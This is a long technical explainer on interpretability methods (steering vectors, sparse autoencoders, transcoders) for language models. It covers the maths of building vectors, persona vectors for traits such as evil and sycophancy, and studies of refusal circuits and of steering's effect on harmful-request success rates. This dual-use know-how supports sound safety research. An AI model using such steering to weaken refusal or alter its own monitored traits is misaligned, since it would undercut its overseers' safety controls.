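# Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and transcoders: how each finds features in a language model and how they compare

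## What the three methods look for inside a language model

Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and transcoders are three techniques for studying, and in some cases changing, what happens inside a large language model as it processes text. They belong to interpretability, the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Anyone with a copy of a model can record its internal state, but that state is a very long list of numbers that training doesn't label. All three techniques search these numbers for directions that a person can understand, such as a direction for French text or for flattery.

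A steering vector is a single direction for one concept that a researcher picks beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activity, without being given any concepts in advance. It then describes each internal state as a mix of a few of those directions. A transcoder has nearly the same design, but it learns to predict the output of one layer of the model from that layer's input.

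### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer.

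A block does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one block as two additions, leaving out a normalising step that rescales the vector:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added, so a vector that layer 5 adds is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. For the same reason, a researcher can add a vector at a middle layer and have later layers respond to it.

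Attention, the first of the two additions, moves information between tokens. It is how the vector for "it" can pick up something from a noun ten words earlier. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) handles each token separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of $W_1$ is a template that the layer compares with the activation by taking their dot product. The layer adds an offset to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each resulting number scales one column of $W_2$, and the layer adds the sum of the scaled columns to the residual stream. A neuron is one of these hidden units, consisting of a row of $W_1$, the matching column of $W_2$, and a number that measures how strongly the neuron fires. A layer typically has many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Newer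 models such as Llama 3 use a gated version of the formula, with an extra multiplication, but their hidden layers are still wider than the residual stream.

### From neurons to directions

Neurons are the obvious place to start looking, since each is a single number that changes with the text. Some are easy to interpret, such as those that detect French. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which switching off one such neuron raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

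Many neurons are much harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, analyzed a transformer with a single block and 512 neurons. One neuron fired for Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can infer very little about the input from its firing. Even when a neuron seems to respond to one kind of text, the apparent pattern may be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the texts that most activated a randomly chosen direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activated a trained neuron.

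The residual stream has no neurons to read, because no operation there singles out individual coordinates. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with a different number in every coordinate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that such a space has no "privileged basis". An MLP layer does have one, made up of its neurons, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately.

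The usual alternative, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction, which may involve all the coordinates. If $\phi$ is the direction for French, then the dot product $\phi^\top h$ should indicate how much "French" the activation $h$ contains, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the output towards French. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect models to store concepts this way. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product, so it can detect a concept stored as a direction in a single step, whereas other formats would require extra layers.

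The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that some concepts have directions, and the strong version is that all of them do. Successful steering and linear classifiers support the weak version. The days of the week and the months are evidence against the strong version, because some models arrange them in a circle within a plane, so no single direction captures them. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that works in some settings, which seems about right. Steering vectors don't require the strong version, since the method needs only the concept under study to have a usable direction.

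### How three concepts can share two dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Without overlap, a model with a few thousand dimensions could therefore store only a few thousand concepts, and searching for more would be pointless.

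Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Take a flat plane and give three concepts an arrow each, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- red: $(1,\ 0)$
- green: $(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$
- blue: $(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$

A colour is stored as the sum of the arrows, each scaled by the amount of its concept. The amounts are read back by taking the dot product of this sum with each arrow and setting negative results to zero.

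If only red is present, with strength 1, the stored point is $(1, 0)$, and the three dot products are 1 for red and $-\tfrac12$ for each of the others. Setting the negatives to zero recovers the input exactly, even though three concepts share two dimensions. If red and blue are both present at strength 1, the dot products for red, green and blue are $\tfrac12$, $-1$ and $\tfrac12$. Setting the negative to zero then leaves the right pair, but at half strength. If all three are equally strong, the arrows cancel and the stored point is $(0, 0)$, so no method can distinguish this input from an empty one. Partial mixtures can also be indistinguishable, since a dark red with amounts $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ and a salmon pink with amounts $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ are both stored at $(\tfrac13, 0)$.

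So the trick works if few concepts are present at once, a condition known as sparsity. This is plausible for text, since any given sentence is about very few of the things that sentences can be about. High dimensions also have far more room than the plane suggests, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. Ivanitskiy and colleagues worked out how much room there is in a simplified model where each concept is either on or off. If the directions are well spaced, dot products followed by an offset and a ReLU recover the right set of concepts with high probability when the number switched on is of order $d/\log n$, where $n$ is the total number of concepts. Recovery of every possible combination is guaranteed only up to about $\sqrt{d}$ active concepts. A basic SAE uses the same kind of read-out, which gives some reason to hope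 that such a simple network could recover the concepts in a language model.

Small networks learn this arrangement on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

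Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons neatly. With more directions than neurons, every neuron's axis must cut across several of them, so each neuron responds to several unrelated things. The remedy that follows is to stop reading neurons and search for the directions themselves. Standard tools such as principal component analysis cannot do this, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions on their 512 neurons, and wrote each activation $x$ as a sum

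$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

in which $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on that input, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a property that the model represents and for an entry in such a learned dictionary. It is clearer to call the property a concept and keep "feature" for the learned entry, since whether the two coincide is one of the main things in dispute.

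A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, so finding polysemantic neurons doesn't necessarily mean a model uses superposition. If two concepts are stored at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons will be polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give another example, a model with one on-off neuron and four possible inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model must split its prediction among three tokens for the other inputs, and its average loss is about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training would favor the polysemantic neuron.

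Superposition therefore remains a hypothesis for large language models, and recent work has begun to challenge it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced over half of all transcoder feature activity in late layers to features that match single neurons. But the residual stream has no privileged axes, whether or not it holds concepts in superposition, so researchers who study it still have to look for directions.

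### What goes in and what comes out

| Method | What it takes in | What it learns | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | A named concept, and activations from texts that differ in it | One direction | A vector to add to activations or to measure them along |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations from one place in the model | A dictionary of features that rebuilds the same activation | The few features active in the current state; names come later |
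| Transcoder | The inputs and outputs of an MLP layer, unlabelled | A dictionary of features that predicts the output from the input | The few features that stand in for the layer's computation; names come later |

To find a steering vector, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as flattery. They collect flattering and plain replies, and the method returns a direction for whatever differs between the two sets. This may include incidental differences, such as length. The method also cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

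An SAE or a transcoder can, at least in principle, find concepts that nobody specified in advance, which is most of their appeal. However, their features are numbered entries, and someone must work out afterwards what each one means. They also rest on stronger assumptions than a steering vector does. The concepts have to be directions, only a few can be active at a time, and training has to find the directions the model uses, even though a different set might rebuild the activations equally well. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE produces a dictionary even when its assumptions fail, so getting a dictionary is not evidence that they hold.

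A transcoder describes the computation a layer performs, whereas an SAE describes the model's state at a given point. An SAE can show that a feature for French is active before an MLP layer and that a feature for Paris is active after it, but not how the layer got from one to the other. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this is hard to recover because an SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it through the layer produces an unmanageably large diagram. A transcoder replaces these neurons with a few features, each of which reads one direction from the layer's input and writes another to its output.

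### "Top-down" and "bottom-up"

Researchers often call steering vectors "top-down" and the two dictionary methods "bottom-up". *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) popularized the first label, borrowing a contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. The paper grouped existing work on neurons and circuits (small subnetworks that carry out a particular task) with the first school and proposed to start with high-level concepts instead. In this approach, a researcher picks a concept such as honesty, gives the model inputs that bring it out, records the activity of a whole layer, and fits a direction to that activity.

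They argued that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work, and doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because some networks keep working after entire layers are removed. The practical objection is stronger, because a network with backup routes could still consist of circuits, even though it is harder to describe that way.

Their paper came out in October 2023, the same month as *Towards Monosemanticity*, and contrasted its approach with the "bottom-up" study of neurons and circuits. Later authors extended "bottom-up" to methods that learn a dictionary. For example, a LessWrong forum post, *comparing the effectiveness of top down and bottom up*, uses "top-down" for steering from contrasting examples and "bottom-up" for steering through SAE features. Usage is not settled. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* applies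 both labels to steering vectors, with "function vectors" as bottom-up and "in-context vectors" as top-down.

The labels are best used to describe whether a method starts with a concept or a dictionary. They don't reliably distinguish what the methods find, because SAE features and steering vectors are both patterns across a whole layer. When researchers fit an SAE to the residual stream at some layer, its feature directions lie in the same space as a steering vector from that layer, so they can measure the angle between a vector for refusal and every feature in the dictionary.

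## How a steering vector is built and applied

The most common way to build a steering vector is to subtract one average activation from another. For flattery, a researcher might give a model the same questions twice, once with an instruction to flatter the user and once with an instruction to answer plainly. They record the activation at one layer and one token of each text, then subtract the average of the plain set from the average of the flattering set:

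$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets of texts, and $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$. The vector $v$ is the difference between the two sets' mean activations. The subtraction cancels whatever the sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions.

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream while the model generates text:

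$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the output towards the concept, and a negative one pushes it away. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Two methods, Activation Addition in 2023 and Contrastive Activation Addition in 2024, established this approach. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on steering during training, credits them with showing that vectors from contrasting prompts can reliably shift a model's output without changing its weights.

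### An example with three numbers

Suppose activations had only three coordinates and averaged $(2, 1, 0)$ on flattering replies and $(0, 1, 1)$ on plain ones. The steering vector is the first average minus the second, $v = (2, 0, -1)$. Its middle coordinate is zero because the two averages have the same middle coordinate, so steering does not change the middle coordinate of the activations.

Now take the activation $h = (1, 3, 1)$ from some new prompt and add the vector at two strengths:

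- $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $(2,\ 3,\ 0.5)$
- $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5,\ 3,\ -1)$

The dot product with $v$ measures how flattering an activation is. It is $-1$ for the plain average, 4 for the flattering average and 1 for the new activation. Steering at strength 0.5 raises the new activation's dot product to 3.5, slightly below the flattering average. Strength 2 raises it to 11, far above both averages. Later layers may never have received a similar activation in training, which is one reason to expect strong steering to damage the text.

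### Other ways to compute the direction

Taking the difference in means is one way to derive a direction from two sets of activations. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, compares it with several others, each of which optimises something different.

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the activations from texts with the concept, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most. This direction may not represent the concept. If the replies differ more in length than in flattery, PCA may well find a direction for length. Linear artificial tomography, the method of Zou and colleagues, applies PCA to differences between random pairs of activations, after scaling each difference to unit norm.

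A linear probe is a classifier trained by gradient descent to predict whether an activation $h$ came from a text with the concept. Training adjusts a vector $w$ so that the dot product $h \cdot w$, converted to a probability, gives the best predictions. The learned $w$ is then used as the steering vector. Because the probe is trained to detect the concept, it can find a direction that reliably indicates the concept even if later layers make little use of it.

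A researcher can also train the vector on the output itself. They freeze the model, add $w$ to the activation of every token, and adjust $w$ to make a set of desired replies as likely as possible:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\ h \to h + w\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired reply. Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector to detect and steer at once. It first gives each token $i$ a detection score, then adds the vector to every token in proportion to the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text:

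$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w), \qquad h_i \;\to\; h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

As before, training makes the desired replies likely, but it also penalises scores outside the top $k$. This penalty pushes the detector to respond to only a few tokens.

The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) starts from a classifier that need not be linear. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied it to language models, and *Science* published the work in February 2026 under the title *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. At each layer, the algorithm repeats two steps:

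1. Fit a function $f$ that predicts an activation's label from its distance to every training activation, with nearby ones counting more. A matrix $M$, which starts as the identity, sets how much each direction contributes to the distance.
2. Compute the gradient of $f$ at each of the $n$ training activations $x_i$, which is the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction most. Replace $M$ with the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$.

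In the next round, differences along influential directions get more weight. After a few rounds, the steering vector is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction with the most influence on the prediction overall. If $f$ were linear, with weights $w$, every gradient would be $w$ and the method would return the same direction as an ordinary probe. It can therefore improve on a probe only where the boundary between the two sets curves. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the labels are needed to determine which direction means "more flattery".

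Beaglehole and colleagues add the resulting vectors at every layer. They can also combine concepts by adding their vectors, for example to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, a news release on the *Science* paper, the team steered models towards 512 concepts. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

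The choice among these formulas may have only a small effect. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared RFM, a logistic probe and the difference in means at a fixed strength. The three methods' average scores were within four points of one another on three of four models. Changing the activations that go into the formula can have a much larger effect.

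### Which texts and which token

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) used the same 512 concepts to test the choice of token. Each prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B for its thoughts on a general statement, such as that truth is objective. Half the prompts began by telling the model to adopt the concept, for example to speak as someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same formatting tokens: a header-opening marker, the word "assistant", a header-closing marker and a line break.

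Vectors built from activations at the opening marker could steer the model towards 74.5% of the fears in the set, compared with 9% to 12% for any of the other three tokens. For moods, the closing marker worked better, at 99% compared with 72.5% for the opening marker. Someone who tried only the closing marker could easily have concluded that language models have no usable direction for most fears.

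Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, the token that attends most to the instruction. Across all the concepts, this raised the success rate from 49.3% with the closing marker at every layer to 78.2%. An instruction to fear snakes should affect the answers to some questions more than others, so they then replaced the yes-or-no labels with a measure of how strongly each prompt's token attended to the instruction, which raised the success rate above 90%.

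The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of token. A natural approach is to collect replies that show the behaviour and average their activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered towards objects such as cats and coffee, styles such as anger or heavy use of emoji, refusal, and nonsense. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model found it both readable and on target, so "cat cat cat cat" was a failure. The table gives the average success rate for each source of activations.

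| Text that supplies the activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, with no answer yet | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Vectors built from answers alone worked worst, although the behaviour is easiest to see in them. The best activations came from just before the model starts to answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do more than what the text already contains.

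This idea is hard to test with style, because a model halfway through an angry reply is also about to write more anger. The researchers therefore used 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving the antonym of "big", where the task is complete once the model writes "small". Vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors from texts that included it. In another test, the researchers took vectors from the texts with instructions, questions and answers, and removed the part that lay along a direction computed from pre-answer activations. Steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so some of the benefit of including answers appears to come from the same preparatory signal.

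Ye and colleagues' most practical result is a better way to build the comparison set. A prompt might contain an instruction to talk about dogs, three examples, and a final question with an unfinished answer that stops at "with my". The activation at that point reflects dogs, but also the final question and the unfinished answer. Ye and colleagues ran the question and unfinished answer again without the instruction or examples, and subtracted the second activation from the first. Averaging these differences gave success rates of 86%, 55% and 73% on the three models, compared with 60%, 35% and 58% for ordinary contrasting prompts. The formula is still a difference in means, and the gain comes from using a set $D^-$ that matches $D^+$ in everything but the concept.

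The absolute figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result over a grid of layers and strengths. The ranking is more reliable, since the pre-answer sources still beat averaged answers by 20 to 41 points when the settings were chosen on one set of questions and tested on another.

### Which layer and how strong

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying several. Middle layers tend to work best in small models, and Davarmanesh and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, tokens attended unusually strongly to the instruction mainly in blocks 5 to 20, and hardly at all in the first and last few. But in larger models these blocks were elsewhere, near the front of Llama 3.3 70B and near the back of the larger Qwen models, so a layer that works in one model may be a poor choice in another.

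Researchers also disagree on how many layers to steer. Many steer one, while Beaglehole and colleagues steer all of them. Davarmanesh and colleagues got their best results for Llama 3.1 8B by steering every block. For the 70B model, steering about 70 blocks worked best, but steering half of the blocks worked nearly as well.

A steering strength means little without knowing the size of the activations, which varies between models and layers. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, get around this by scaling the vector to length one and then multiplying by $\mu$, the average length of an activation at that layer:

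$$h \;\to\; h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of $c = 0.1$ then always means a push one tenth as long as a typical activation.

The usual way to set the strength is a grid search. The researcher generates replies at each of several strengths, has people or a judge model score them, and keeps the best. Hsu and colleagues object that any single value will be too strong for some inputs and too weak for others. Their alternative keeps the direction $d$ fixed but computes the strength afresh for each token, from the activation itself:

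$$h \;\to\; h + (c \cdot [h,\ 1])\, d$$

The vector $c$ is now a second learned vector, and the 1 allows for a constant term. They trained it on ten examples of desired replies per task. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average score over 11 tasks rose from 65% to 87%, and tuning took under three minutes instead of an hour. Across their four models, the average gain was negligible for positive sentiment (86% to 87.5%) but large for step-by-step arithmetic (42% to 76%).

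In one control experiment, they replaced the concept direction with a random one. At a fixed strength, the random direction scored only 32% on Qwen2.5 7B. When training set the strength for each token, it scored 72%, higher than the concept direction at a fixed strength. On the other three models, the random direction with learned strengths scored lower than the concept direction at a fixed strength, but still far higher than random directions at a fixed strength. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept, at least when training has also tuned the strength for each token.

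### Adding a direction and projecting it out

To suppress a concept, a researcher can add the vector with a negative strength, or project it out. Projection removes whatever part of the activation lies along the vector:

$$h \;\to\; h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

In the three-number example, $h \cdot v = 1$ and $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 5$, so projection subtracts $0.2v$ and leaves $(0.6,\ 3,\ 1.2)$, whose dot product with $v$ is zero. Steering at $\alpha = -0.2$ would give the same result for this activation, but it changes every activation's dot product with $v$ by the same amount. It lowers that of the flattering average $(2, 1, 0)$ only from 4 to 3. Projection subtracts $0.8v$ from that average, bringing its dot product with $v$ to zero, as it does for every activation.

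Ordinary text does not necessarily average zero, however. The plain replies in the example averaged $-1$, so projection would leave the model slightly more flattering than those replies. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, guard against this by subtracting the average activation on neutral prompts before computing the vector. They also give more weight to texts on which the model's own output leans strongly one way.

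They combine the two operations to test models for bias in simulated decisions such as credit scoring. They remove the part of the model's activation for each applicant that lies along a gender direction, then add a fixed amount of that direction and see whether the prediction changes. Without the first step, an applicant whose profile already suggested a woman would end up further along the direction than one whose profile suggested a man, making the results hard to compare. The test often indicated that predictions depended substantially on gender or race where editing the text of the application had shown little effect.

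### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied the difference in means to character traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and automated most of the work. They called the results persona vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who reuse the method, describe how it gets from a description of a trait to a vector:

1. Write contrasting instructions from the description, one set that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
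2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail on either.
4. Average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer, and take the difference in means.

Their own version used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction to get 100 answers per trait. Nobody has to label texts by hand, but the method only works if the model can write the examples and doesn't refuse to. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports this problem after applying the method to 53 traits in two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so there was nothing to average. A vector from a finetuned copy of the model still worked in the original, so the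 direction existed there even though the standard method could not find it.

Zeng and colleagues also found that 24 of the 53 traits were already so strong in Qwen3-8B that steering barely changed them. These included empathy and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. Another 28 traits were weak by default and grew stronger under steering.

Step 4 averages over the answer, and the findings of Ye and colleagues seem to be evidence against doing so. They note that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about source texts, based on a few traits. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the persona method keeps the instruction in the context while the model answers. Its nearest equivalent in the table above is therefore the average over instruction, question and answer, which came second at 42.6%.

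Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted steering vectors for personas from successive snapshots of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and found usable ones after 0.22% of its pretraining. These earliest vectors steered the finished chat model even though their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. Later training therefore seems to adjust how readily a persona appears more than it creates the persona.

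A persona vector can also measure a trait, because its dot product with an activation estimates how strongly the trait is present. Developers can track this value during a conversation, or compare it before and after finetuning to see whether the model's character has changed. They can also score training examples to predict such a change, and filter out examples that score high for an unwanted trait. However, Hsu and colleagues found that directions from ordinary finetuning steered well but detected concepts only slightly better than random directions, whereas RFM directions did both well.

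Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during training, in a technique they call preventative steering. If a dataset would make a model more sycophantic, the developer adds the sycophancy vector while finetuning on it and removes the vector afterwards. Finetuning changes the weights only as much as needed to fit the data, so if the vector already supplies the sycophancy, the weights need to change less to produce it. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) extended the technique to teaching a model new facts and looked for side effects on harmless data. They favoured it over subtracting the vector during use because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

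In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models and got more mixed results. Finetuning on examples of a trait raised the trait's expression to 89–100%. At the highest strength they tried, steering reduced sycophancy to 28% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 60% and 76% on the two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above on all three. MMLU scores hardly changed, which matches Chen and Arditi's earlier finding.

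The models did change in how often they refused harmful requests. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests in the HarmBench test fell from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 61% to 22% on Llama, a much larger effect than the vector had on hallucination itself. Tang and colleagues suspect that the finetuning data had weakened refusal and that the vector largely counteracted this. The sycophancy vector, however, raised the success rate on Llama from 8% to 12%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise, but the large drops appeared on all three models.

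## What a steering vector does inside the model, and when it fails

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer, and the later layers produce the change in the text. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced how this happens for refusal in three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B) in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026).

### Following the vector through later layers

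The researchers ran each model twice on the same text, with and without steering. The two runs are identical up to the steering layer, so every later difference comes from the vector. They treated the model as a network of connections, each leading from the output of one component, such as an MLP layer, to the input of a later one. For each connection, they estimated how much its steered value alone would push the model towards the steered run's next token. They then steered the model again while holding all but the connections with the highest estimates at their unsteered values.

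About a tenth of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma) carried 85% of the effect. The remaining connections carried almost none of it on their own.

Cheng and colleagues compared three steering vectors in Gemma and Llama, one computed as a difference in means and two trained on the model's output. They pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and the circuit found for one vector also accounted for most of the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large accounted for less than 10% of the effect.

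A steering vector could affect an attention head through its scores, which set how much the head takes from each earlier token, and through its values, the vectors that carry information from those tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that adding a vector to the residual stream changes the inputs to both, as well as the input to the MLP layer. Cheng and colleagues separated these routes by blocking one at a time while the model generated text.

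| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.83% |
| All changes to attention values | 64% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on attention values | 47% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on MLP inputs | 45% |

So the vector mainly changes what the heads copy, and has little effect on where they look. One likely reason is that the researchers added the same vector at every token, so a head picks up about the same amount of it wherever it looks. Up to a scaling factor, the vector's direct contribution to the output of head $h$ is the same for every prompt:

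$$(s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV}^{h}$$

Here $s$ is the steering vector, $\gamma$ holds the learned weights of the normalising step (multiplied entry by entry), and $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. Cheng and colleagues looked up which words in the model's vocabulary each contribution favoured. One head's contribution in Gemma favoured "prohibition" and "forbidding", even when the steering vector was a trained one that favoured only unrelated fragments. Later heads can therefore turn a vector that looks meaningless into a contribution that favours recognisable words.

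The researchers could also remove most of a vector's entries and keep most of its performance. They set entries to zero if changing them had little effect on the output, which removed about 85% in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Dropping up to about 40% of entries at random also did little harm. This is not very surprising, because the vector that remains after a 40% drop still has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ to the original.

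These results come from one behaviour and one layer per model, and the researchers did not closely examine what the MLP layers do with the vector. Attention scores may matter more in other settings, because *Don't Lose Focus* describes effective methods that steer only the queries, one of the two inputs to the scores.

### Examples that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average but fail on many individual examples. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were among the first to look at individual examples, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and opinions, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured how much the model preferred the target answer at seven steering strengths from $-1.5$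 to $1.5$, and fitted a line to the results. The slope of this line, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector moves the model toward the target answer and negative if it moves the model away from it.

Every set contained some questions with negative slopes. In several sets, almost half the questions moved the wrong way.

Part of the variation came from the form of the answers rather than the concept. The researchers had balanced the data so that the target answer was A as often as B, which should keep the vector from simply meaning "answer A". Even so, the model was easier to steer when the target answer had one letter rather than the other, and the easier letter differed between sets. For some sets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions, but for others most of it remained unexplained. The same sets tended to be steerable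 in both models, so steerability seems to depend more on the concept or its examples than on the model.

### Predicting which concepts will steer

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations used to build a vector. Braun built a vector for each of 36 of these question sets on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs of answers per vector, and tested each one on 500 questions. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

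The first predictor was whether the pairs' differences point in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs give $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their average, $(3, 0)$, is almost as long as either of them and has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to both. If the pairs give $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ instead, no single vector can make both changes. Most of each difference cancels, leaving an average of $(1, 0)$, which is less than a third as long as either difference and has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to each.

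Braun found this kind of cancellation in the sets that steered badly. In the most steerable sets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average vector, and in the least steerable sets they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a set are equally long, their average cosine similarity to that vector is about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

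The second predictor was how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two group means and divided the gap between the means by the typical spread within a group. In sets with a larger value, steering had a stronger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

More data would probably not have helped the weak sets, since most vectors had nearly stopped changing by 150 pairs. Changing the prompts did not help much either. Braun tried seven kinds, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well on average, and sets that steered badly with one kind of prompt tended to steer badly with the others. Ye and colleagues did find large differences between source texts, but they judged whole replies, which a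 poor vector can degrade in many more ways than the choice between two answer tokens that Braun measured.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the idea more widely, on 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

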